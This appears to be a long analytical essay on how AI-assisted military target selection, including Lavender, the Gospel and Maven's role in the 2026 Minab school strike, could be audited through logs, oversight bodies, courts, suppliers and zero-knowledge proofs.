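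This dispute may be partly about wording, because a database that combines sources could also produce a score. But the denial is hard to reconcile with a talk the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, before the war. He described starting from known members of an armed group, calculating features of the people around them, ranking the results and setting a threshold. He said the unit had used such a tool in the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and stressed that people made the decisions. The talk is good evidence that Israel had the method by 2021, but it does not show what Lavender did in 2023.

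The army cited its directives, which set out the independent checks analysts must make, while the officers described what they did in practice. Both accounts could be accurate if analysts ignored the directives.

### What the 90 per cent leaves out

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then authorised its sweeping use. Even if that figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have had no such affiliation. Four things about the check remain unknown:

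- *The size of the sample.* The article gives only "several hundred". The margin of error would be about four percentage points either way for 200 people and two points for 900, so this matters least.
- *Who was in it.* The staff may have sampled the list as it stood that week, but the threshold moved afterwards. If the list then held 10,000 names and was 90 per cent right, and the army later added 27,000 names that were 60 per cent right, precision across the whole list would be 68 per cent. Those numbers are invented, but a lower threshold usually does let in weaker cases.
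- *Who judged the answers.* Analysts who consulted the same files as the system would have repeated some of its mistakes.
- *Which definition they used.* "Affiliated with Hamas" could cover a clerk in a ministry, whom the law of war protects from attack. A checker who counted the clerk as a correct answer would raise the accuracy figure by including people the army may not target.

The last of these is the most serious, because if the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who labelled the training data, the test could have produced a high score even if the list was unlawful.

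### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, whereas Lavender recommends people. The Israeli army acknowledged the Gospel on its own website in November 2023, describing it as a tool that quickly extracts intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that a targeting system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before that.

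Neither source gives the features or an error rate. The army said its goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification, but the match would also be complete if analysts simply accepted whatever the software recommended.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented failure of target selection in the Iran war is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

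Public evidence establishes some of what happened. According to the legal site Just Security, missiles hit the compound three times during morning lessons. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second strike hit directly. Video that the investigative group Bellingcat traced to the area shows a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting the neighbouring naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards the same day. Munitions experts judged that photographs of missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk.

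Satellite images that anyone could have bought before the war show that the school and the base shared one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. One from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

The number of dead is less certain. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156 in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Amnesty International's total is also 156 and may come from the same list. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children,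 in a September investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Nobody seems to have explained why state media and the prosecutor differ by 48 children.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump conceded in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been to blame, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive.

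### Old records and ignored warnings

Early reports disagreed about why the school was hit. In March, a source told The Washington Post (2026) that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missile had gone astray or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. Later reports point to an old intelligence record that still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

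An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg investigation. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing MIDB with a more automated system called MARS.

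CNN found that people in the military knew the records were old. The platform staff use to prepare targets had alerts to re-verify old information, but senior commanders disregarded them, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites for later. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike, Cohen (2026) reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

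All of these sources are anonymous. Bloomberg and CNN both report the old record and the analyst's note that did not get through, which makes those claims more credible, though they may have relied on some of the same officials or unreleased findings. Satellite images independently confirm that the record was wrong. The claim that alerts were ignored is weaker because it comes only from insiders.

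If the accounts are right, any record that named the Revolutionary Guards met the criteria in practice, however old it was, even though the alerts meant that staff were supposed to check old records again. American doctrine does not require a more thorough check called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom, the US command that carried out the strike, vetted targets before the war, but nobody has published what it did for this target.

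### The undisclosed part played by AI

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that staff entered the site, still wrongly classified, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day. The system cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The same officials said some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

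Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and said there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built a tool into Maven that re-examines the intelligence and flags inconsistencies. If so, Maven probably had no equivalent check before the strike, and the staff were wrong to count on one.

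This does not conflict with CNN's report that alerts in the databases and the target-preparation platform were ignored, because those alerts may never have reached people working in Maven. Who was at fault depends in large part on whether they did.

It remains unclear how the AI affected the school's place on the list. A model may have ranked it above other sites, or people may have chosen it and used Maven only to assign a missile. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, maintains that humans make the final decisions. His statement is consistent with either possibility, as long as a person approved the strike.

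United Nations investigators settled none of this, but they concluded in September that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check the target, and that this "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. They found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The school's appearance was public, so the investigators could judge whether the attackers had checked it properly without knowing how the software ranked the school.

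### Where the official investigation stands

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April, and Centcom has held them since. A US official told CNN that Centcom needed to investigate further because the failures went back years.

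Centcom also let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from the interviews. By early July nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a major incident, while the US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage.

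In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report on the Iran school strike would not be published until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had described the report as nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November there was still no official explanation of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic.

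Congress is considering a House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give the investigation report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days do not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished, which weakens the deadline. Even a published report might leave out how Maven ranked the site, since the bill covers the investigators' report but not the system's logs.

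### Why a wrong strike seldom identifies the criteria

Suppose the reporters had found no sources and had only the ruins, the missile fragments and the satellite images. At least five faults could have led to the same strike, alone or together:

| Fault | What could have happened at Minab |
|---|---|
| Data | The record still described the school as a naval facility |
| Model | The software ranked the site highly because of some irrelevant feature |
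| Threshold | Planners went further down the list than usual because they needed 1,000 targets |
| Reviewer | Someone had a recent image of the school available and did not look at it |
| Order | A commander told staff to go ahead without updating old records |

The reporting supports the first and last of these and partly supports the fourth. Nobody has published evidence for or against the second or third.

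The ruins don't help an investigator tell whether an old record or a faulty model caused the strike, because both would send the missile to the same building. If the investigator initially thinks an old record is twice as likely to be the cause, the odds remain two to one after the damage is examined. The investigator then finds the input record, which lists the site as a naval facility and has not changed for ten years. If such a record would turn up in 90 per cent of the cases caused by old data and in 10 per cent of those caused by a faulty model, the odds rise to 18 to one.

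Investigators cannot tell from the damage alone whether software was involved in a strike. NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade long before Maven existed, and an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians after a misidentification. An error by a machine-learning model could have produced the same outcome in either case.

A correct strike reveals no more about a system's criteria than a mistaken one, because the system can pick a real command post for the wrong reason. Many strikes together can reveal more. If 40 of 50 wrongly bombed buildings stood on land that had once belonged to a military base, investigators would have good reason to suspect that the system relied on outdated records. But to know whether former military land was a criterion, they would also need a list of the buildings that the software evaluated but did not select, which nobody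 outside the military has.

### The records that would tell the causes apart

Six kinds of record would let an investigator reconstruct most selections.

The first is every input the system used, with its collection date and the date of its last change. For Minab, this would show what the record contained on 28 February, how old the imagery was, and whether the inputs included the analyst's note from 2019. Without dates, a later correction could make it look as if the staff had the right information all along.

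Investigators also need the exact version of the model and its settings so they can rerun the selection with the original inputs, then change one thing at a time. If correcting the site's classification to "school" removes it from the list, the old record was decisive. If the site stays on the list, the model is also faulty. This applies the paired-input test to a real case, and it works only if the military keeps old versions when it updates the software.

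An investigator needs both the site's score and the threshold for selection. A site that scored 81 against a threshold of 80 would have been left out if the threshold had been slightly higher, so the investigator would want to know who chose 80 and when. A site that scored 99 would have been selected under any reasonable threshold, so the investigator would look at the data or the model instead. If the software ranks targets instead of scoring them, the investigator needs the site's rank and the number of targets that planners took from the list.

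Another record would show what else the reviewer could see, including the other candidates and any warnings. It would help establish whether somebody dismissed the alert about old intelligence or whether the alert appeared only in a different program, in which case the software's designers share the blame. The other candidates would also provide the unselected cases that a study of strikes lacks.

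The last record shows which files and images the reviewer opened, how long they spent, what they approved or rejected, and on whose instruction. Such logs could settle the dispute over whether analysts spent only about 20 seconds reviewing each target Lavender marked. The Israeli army could publish the median time between opening a person's file and approving the target, and the share of cases in which the analyst consulted a source that Lavender had not used. Neither figure would identify a target or reveal which features Lavender uses.

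Storage is a minor obstacle. If each case took up 100 megabytes, records of the 13,000 targets that the United States reported striking in Iran would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping records of the candidates that planners did not select would take more space, perhaps much more if the inputs include video. A bigger difficulty is that the system has to save everything automatically at the time, since nobody knows in advance which strike will need investigating.

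Commanders may also be reluctant to create a precise record of their own mistakes. An investigator would need some assurance that nobody had edited the log after a bad strike, and an ordinary database controlled by the same command can't provide it.

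## What cleared inspectors, courts and suppliers can check

Someone outside the command would have to hold a copy of such a log or be able to check it. Several kinds of outsider already handle secret material. Their usefulness as auditors would depend on what they are allowed to see, whether they have staff who can test a model, how independent they are of the operator, and how much they are allowed to publish.

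| | May see | Technical staff | Independence | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Classified files, unless the defence secretary stops the inquiry | Mainly auditors and investigators | Part of the Pentagon, and the president can dismiss its head | Reports with redactions |
| Dutch intelligence oversight committee | Records inside the services' own systems | Some computer specialists | Separate from the services | Public reports, some with secret annexes |
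| Committee of Congress | What it can compel or the Pentagon agrees to show | Few, but it can call on the GAO | Separate branch, though the majority party controls its powers | Findings, usually after officials have cleared them |
| Court | What the parties put before it | None of its own | Strong | Rulings without the classified parts |
| Supplier | Its own model, and the customer's data only by agreement | The best | Depends on the customer for revenue | What the contract and secrecy rules allow |

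### The Pentagon's inspector general

American law gives the Pentagon's inspector general wide access to files and staff. But the defence secretary can stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers stopping it necessary for national security and explains his decision to Congress. An inquiry into target-selection software would almost certainly need both such plans and intelligence.

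A May review by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) shows what its inspectors can find out and where officials can stop them. It covered a 2022 plan of 133 actions for reducing civilian harm, not targeting software. The inspectors requested documents, visited two sites and met nine non-governmental organisations. They found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, though an appendix lists only six.

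That month two senior officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. The senior steering committee, which had met seven times in two years, stopped meeting after December 2024. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the law requires the Pentagon to run, lost staff and leaders. The Army stopped paying for a data platform that was due to open in October 2025 and had already passed three of its five test releases. None of the 11 objectives was fully in place by the end of September 2025.

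The loss of the platform matters most for verification, because the platform would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form that inspectors could have searched for a cause common to many wrong strikes. The Intercept (2026) reported that the commander overseeing the war in Iran said, in the same week the review came out, that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026) cites a cut in Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has little ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting.

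One of the plan's actions, which bears directly on target selection, required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for degrees of certainty. Suppose two offices each nominate 1,000 targets as "probable", but one uses the word for a 60 per cent chance and the other for 85 per cent. The first list would contain about 400 mistakes and the second about 150, although both offices followed the same written criterion. The inspectors concluded that the Joint Staff's work might not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disagreed.

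Policy officials refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting and denied them the tool for tracking the plan's progress. One official called the tool's data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had checked the commands' reports against documents, but the inspectors could not use the tool to confirm this. Inspectors may find it even harder to get a targeting system's logs.

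Critics also doubt the office's independence. The previous inspector general was suddenly dismissed during the review, and Just Security notes concerns about his successor's earlier ties to the Trump administration. A former head of harm assessments at the Center of Excellence called the review a "whitewash", according to The Intercept. Still, the review's findings embarrassed the Pentagon and largely agreed with earlier outside research. The office was weak because it could not make the Pentagon act. Both of its recommendations remained unresolved, and the under secretary for policy saw no need for a plan to comply with the law, since the Center still had full-time staff.

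In May the DoD Office of Inspector General also announced an evaluation of the targeting cycle at Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America. That subject is much closer to target selection. The inspectors could compare the written criteria with the targets that staff nominated, provided they also get the records of rejected candidates.

### Dutch inspectors inside the intelligence services

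In the Netherlands, a specialised body, the CTIVD, oversees the civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and its military counterpart, the MIVD. CTIVD staff can enter the services' systems and retrieve records themselves, so they don't depend on a sample the services chose.

A 2017 law lets the services analyse data automatically by comparing datasets, searching them with profiles and looking for patterns. It forbids them to act against a person based solely on the results. An inspector can therefore check whether the services had permission for the analysis and whether anyone examined other evidence before acting on it. If an analyst typed in a profile, the inspector can also read the selection criteria directly. Checking a trained model's criteria would require the kinds of test described earlier, and a record of who ran the model would not be enough.

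In *Voortgangsrapportage III*, its third progress report on the new law, the CTIVD planned sample checks of automated analysis and of the services' deletion of irrelevant data. It wrote in its next report that the pandemic had kept it from completing either, but that the preliminary findings had contributed to its conclusions. In a later annual report, it announced work on the services' use of AI and automated analysis. Even a body with legal access and technical staff can thus take years to examine one kind of software, and a model may have changed several times by then.

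The committee's 2026 report on bulk datasets, which contain data on large numbers of people, covered the material that such software searches. According to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), the CTIVD found that too many people had access to the data, and that the services kept it too long and used it for purposes the rules did not allow. Bits of Freedom is a digital rights group that has long criticised the services, but the ministers conceded much of this in their reply, published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). They traced many of the findings to the technical management of the data and to checks on who had access to it. They promised to link access automatically to the period of each permission and to extend internal logging.

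Better logging would help the inspectors too, because an inspector who samples from a log cannot select a search that the system never recorded.

*Over het verstrekken van persoonsgegevens aan buitenlandse diensten met een verhoogd risicoprofiel* (2021), the CTIVD's report on giving personal data to riskier foreign services, has a public summary of findings, a more detailed public annex and a secret annex. A report on a selection system could follow the same pattern, with error rates in the public part and features in the secret annex.

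### What a committee of Congress can demand

A congressional committee can hold closed hearings, subpoena documents and make funding depend on an answer. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme is the most thorough recent example. Committee staff went through more than six million pages of the agency's records and contradicted many of its public claims. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, nearly six years after the study began, while the full report of some 6,700 pages stayed classified. However, those staff were reading cables and emails, and a committee that obtained a model's weights would have to borrow people who could test them.

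Much of the recent pressure on the Pentagon has come from members of the minority party, whose letters have no legal force. After the Minab school strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that they also asked at what point a person reviews AI output, whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and whether anyone had verified it. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic senators sought a wider probe in September.

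*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) proposes questions for Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. A yes to "Did a human verify the target?" would reveal nothing about the criteria, since the reviewer may have read the same outdated record as the software. A committee would learn more by asking what the threshold was on the first day of the war, who could change it, how many candidates reviewers rejected, and whether anyone had tested the effect of old records. It could hear the answers in a closed session.

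A committee also needs to know that the records it would check still exist. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked the White House for a closed briefing by 11 November on the president's use of chatbots, including the rules for keeping users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they presented the Minab strike and a near-interception of a misidentified ship as examples of AI misuse. The public evidence does not show that the Minab strike involved AI misuse, but records of inputs and outputs would help to establish whether it did. One pending bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of target selection, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

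Members of Congress who believe the Pentagon is breaking the law may not be able to stop it. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that defunding the civilian-harm programme was illegal. To enforce that view, he would need a majority willing to use a subpoena or withhold money.

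### Two journalists who sued over a kill list

Courts can order a government to produce evidence only if someone brings a case they will hear. In March 2017, Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom SKYNET scored highly, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American freelance reporter in Syria, sued the CIA, the Pentagon and other parts of the US government. They claimed to be on what they called the Kill List, a list of people whom officials had approved for lethal action. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains that in 2013 the Obama administration set out a process for listing people.

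Kareem's evidence was five near misses in the summer of 2016. Two strikes hit his news organisation's office in Idlib, one hit a place near Aleppo where he had just finished an interview, and a blast went off yards from his car. In the other, according to his complaint, a drone fired an American-made Hellfire missile that destroyed a vehicle belonging to him and his staff and overturned the one he was sitting in.

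The government argued that the list was a matter for the executive alone, according to Courthouse News. In June 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claims but let some of Kareem's proceed. The judge held that courts could not decide whether officials had listed Kareem arbitrarily or contrary to statute, but that she could hear his constitutional claims, such as that he should have had notice and a chance to object. The claims she ruled out would have come closest to testing the criteria, so Kareem could have won without any court deciding whether the criteria were sound.

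Kareem then asked whether the United States had targeted him, on what basis and by what process. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Two senior officials gave the court public declarations, along with classified ones for the judge to read in private. These explained why the information had to stay secret, which is different from helping a judge test a selection. The judge accepted that the case could not continue without classified facts and dismissed it in *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019).

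In January 2021, the appeals court ordered the case dismissed for lack of standing, without ruling on whether state secrets barred it. To have standing, the right to bring a case, a person must plausibly allege a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Henderson (2021), in *Kareem v. Haspel*, wrote for the court that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States carried out the strikes or aimed them at him. Idlib and Aleppo were major battlefields in a war that involved Syria, Russia, Iran, Turkey and several armed groups.

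The conclusion is defensible on the public evidence, because a reporter working on those battlefields might be near five explosions without anyone targeting him. But it leaves a person in Kareem's position with almost no way to sue. He needs evidence that he is on the list before a court will order disclosure, and the government holds that evidence. A person whom software has selected may have even less evidence, since nobody tells him that he had a score.

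### Closed hearings and special advocates

A 1997 British law allows immigration courts that hear national security cases to use special advocates. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and represent the interests of the person excluded from the hearing. They can question the government's witnesses and argue for more disclosure. In 2013 Parliament extended closed hearings to civil claims such as suits for damages.

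A special advocate could have changed Kareem's case at its earliest stage, when the court considered standing. In a closed hearing, the advocate could have found out whether he was on the list, and the judge could have ruled on evidence instead of inference. The government would not have had to tell Kareem the answer if it was secret.

The main objection is that the advocate cannot normally talk to the client after reading the secret evidence. Suppose a system scores a man highly because he changes phones every week. He might repair phones for a living, but the advocate cannot ask him, and he does not know he needs to explain it. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Many special advocates opposed the 2013 extension, calling such hearings inherently unfair.

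This objection is weaker when the dispute is about the criteria than when it is about facts that only the client knows. An advocate with a cleared technical expert could vary the man's record and see which changes affected his score, without asking him anything. But British special advocates have complained that in practice they cannot call expert witnesses. Since 2015, the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint cleared outsiders, including technical experts, to advise it. No similar arrangement exists for people who believe they are on a target list.

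### What a supplier can know about its model

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the practical question of how much a developer can find out about a military customer's use of its model. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes how the dispute began quietly over a contract in February 2026 and became a confrontation over who sets the limits for AI in war. When Anthropic would not lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government moved to end its contracts with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation, and Hegseth refused its request to reconsider the designation.

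The Pentagon makes a serious argument that elected officials and commanders are responsible for the conduct of a war, and that a contractor able to forbid lawful uses would be making military policy without answering to voters. Commanders also need to know that a tool will not stop working mid-operation because its maker objects.

Anthropic's side can reply that "lawful" is a weak limit in this field. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but does not explicitly limit where AI may be used in making them. A developer also knows its model's faults better than the customer does, so it has good reason to refuse uses for which it considers the model unreliable.

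Whoever is right about authority, someone has to check whether the customer respects a limit. On ordinary commercial services, a developer can log requests and scan them for misuse. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the developer can't see requests there unless the contract gives its cleared employees access. Without that access, Anthropic would have to trust the customer to follow its restrictions, much as others have to trust the Pentagon's assurances about human judgment.

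Knowledge of a platform like Maven is also divided among the companies and the military. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, knows how the model performs in the company's own tests. Palantir knows what instructions the platform gives the model and where the answers go. The military has the intelligence files, the decisions and whatever it learns after a strike. Anthropic could therefore know how often Claude mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher in test images, but not whether any such mistake led to an attack.

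A military can reasonably refuse to share the requests it sends to a model with the supplier, because the requests would reveal what it is looking for and where. It could instead let the supplier's cleared staff run tests on the classified network, or share only monthly counts of how often people used the model to rank targets. The counts would be reliable only if someone other than the operator checked how the software categorized the requests.

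Neither arrangement would make the supplier independent. A company that reports a customer's misuse may lose the contract, and the treatment of Anthropic has shown other suppliers how much objecting can hurt a company. A company already in a legal dispute with its customer has the opposite incentive, to make the customer look reckless. The lawsuits may reveal little about targeting, since the judges have to decide whether the government retaliated unlawfully.

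### The case for secrecy

In Kareem's case the trial judge accepted that disclosure could hinder operations in Syria, expose intelligence sources and help a person to evade capture. The risk of evasion is the usual argument for keeping selection criteria secret, and the earlier worked example supports it. The system in that example selected 16,000 members of an armed group and 9,800 other people, a precision of 62 per cent. Suppose the group learns the criteria and half of those members change their behaviour to avoid selection. The system now selects only 8,000 members, but it still selects the 9,800 other people, who do not know the criteria. Precision falls to 45 per cent, and a commander who lowers the threshold to find the missing members will probably add more civilians. Publishing the criteria could therefore endanger the people the audit was meant to protect.

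Evasion can also make the group less effective. Fighters who give up their phones are harder to find, but they also find it harder to coordinate. Some disclosures would not help anyone avoid selection, such as an army's confirmation that religion has no effect on its scores. Disclosing the system's precision would reveal little about how to avoid selection, but an armed group could use the hit rate to estimate how many of its members were still undetected.

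An audit requires disclosure to only a few people, which is the best reply to the argument for secrecy. If 200 engineers and analysts already know a system's features and threshold, admitting ten inspectors raises the number who could leak them by 5 per cent. Snowden had access as a contractor, not as an inspector. The inspectors could use a test copy on the army's premises and take away only an agreed set of results.

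The security risk is therefore a good reason to choose inspectors carefully, but a weak reason to admit none. A small group that works beside an agency for years may come to share its assumptions, including the view that a pay clerk counts as a fighter. Replacing some inspectors regularly would help, as would including at least one who has the technical skill to test the model without the agency's engineers. The public would still have to take the inspectors' word for what they found, though cryptographic proofs are meant to reduce that reliance.

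## Cryptographic proofs about a system that stays secret

An operator can prove some things about a secret model without letting anyone inspect it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short number that fixes the model without revealing it. It can then give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that a statement about the committed model is true and reveals nothing else. For example, the operator could prove that the model gave a certain output for a certain record, or that it got at least 900 of 1,000 agreed test cases right.

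### Committing to a points table

The simplest commitment is a hash, a fingerprint of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one weight in the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. Suppose a system adds up these points and selects anyone with 60 or more:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Contact with a known militant | 40 |
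| Phone spends most nights near one of 12 listed masts | 20 |
| Recent change of phone | 10 |
| Lives in a particular district | 0 |

If the points are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the threshold is at most 400, there are about 42 billion possible rules. At a billion guesses a second, an enemy could hash them all in under a minute and see which one matches. The operator prevents this by adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing it.

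Commitments help prevent owners from passing an audit and then secretly switching to another model. If every later selection must come with a proof about the committed model, the owner cannot switch without publishing a new commitment. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for such audits in which any update to the model invalidates all earlier proofs. This fits Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that audit findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks.

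### Proving that the district carries no points

An inspector wants proof that the district has a weight of zero. The operator commits to each weight separately, in a form that allows arithmetic, called a Pedersen commitment. Both sides agree on two public numbers, g and h, such that nobody knows which power of h equals g. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime number. For a weight w, the operator picks a secret random number r and publishes

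C = g^w × h^r

Any weight could have produced the same C with a different r, so C reveals nothing about w, even to someone with unlimited computing power. If the weight is 0, then g^w = 1 and C = h^r. The operator has to prove that it knows such an r without revealing it.

1. The operator picks a random number k and sends A = h^k.
2. The inspector sends back a random number c.
3. The operator replies with s = k + c × r.
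4. The inspector checks that h^s = A × C^c.

As a small example, let the prime be 23, h = 2 and r = 7. Then 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, so C = 13. The operator picks k = 5 at random and sends A = 9, the remainder of 2^5 = 32. If the inspector sends c = 3, then s = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the operator can send 26 − 22 = 4 instead. The inspector calculates 2^4 = 16 and 9 × 13^3 = 19,773, which also leaves a remainder of 16. Because k was random, any reply from 0 to 10 was equally likely, so the inspector learns nothing about r from the reply of 4.

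If the district's weight were 5, the operator would have to write g^5 × h^r as a power of h alone, which it cannot do without knowing which power of h equals g. It could cheat by guessing c before it sent A. With 11 possible values, the guess would be right one time in 11, but real systems use so many values that a correct guess is practically impossible.

The same commitments can support proofs about individual selections. Suppose a man has contact with a militant and his phone is near a listed mast at night. The inspector can multiply the commitments for those two features to get a commitment to his score of 60, without knowing the weights. The operator can then prove that the score reaches the committed threshold without revealing either number.

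### A valid proof that misses the proxy

The 12 listed masts happen to stand in or beside the district. Suppose they pick up 95 per cent of the people who live there and 1 per cent of those who live elsewhere, regardless of whether those people have contact with a militant. Nobody can reach 60 points without both having such contact and being picked up by a listed mast.

| | Lives in district | Lives elsewhere |
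|---|---|---|
| People with contact | 100 | 400 |
| Selected | 95 | 4 |

Four-fifths of the people with contact live outside the district, but 96 per cent of those selected live in it. The proof that the district carries no points is still valid. The inspector could ask for the same proof about the masts, but only after learning that the system uses them, and the list of features may be secret.

The proof also doesn't verify the names of the features. It shows that the fourth weight is zero, but not that the fourth column of the data contains the district. An operator could fill that column with zeros, label it "district" and put the real district information elsewhere in the data.

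Proofs about outcomes are better at catching proxies. The operator could commit to a set of records that includes each person's district, which the model never uses, and prove the selection rate for people with contact in each place. In this example the rates would be 95 per cent and 1 per cent. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system by Toreini and colleagues that already verifies fairness measures of this kind without revealing the model or the data. But the inspector still has to think to ask about the district, and the records have to be accurate.

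### Proving times for small models

Scaramuzza and colleagues timed their framework on an Apple workstation. Each proof established that a committed model had produced a given output from an approved input. They did not test proofs about fairness or training data.

The smallest model tested, which predicts people's income, has 110 parameters and is the closest to a points table. A proof took 0.4 or 0.6 seconds, depending on the cryptographic software, and checking it took 0.16 to 0.33 seconds. Proving the calculation took roughly 100,000 times as long as doing it, which takes about five millionths of a second. That is still fast enough for an army to use with a simple system. At 0.6 seconds each, proofs for 13,000 selections would take a little over two hours on one such computer. Proofs for a million people screened by the system would take a week, or under two hours on 100 computers.

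The largest models were image-recognition networks with 415,000 to 3.5 million parameters, and a proof for one image took 7.7 to 7.9 seconds. The time barely changed even though the largest network does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software padded all five calculations to the same size. They ran each network only once and give no verification times for them, so the result needs confirming. If it holds, an operator could prove the results of the earlier test on 300 marked ambulances in about 39 minutes.

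The operator must commit to the model before seeing the test, or it could train the model on the test's answers. A zero-knowledge proof hides the model itself, but an inspector who gets a proved output for every record they choose can still work out a simple rule from those outputs, as in any black-box audit. The operator may therefore prefer to prove only the total score.

These proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so developers must first round the model's weights. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the resulting error at up to one part in a thousand. A man who scores 59.98 in the fielded version could score 60.01 in the version covered by the proof.

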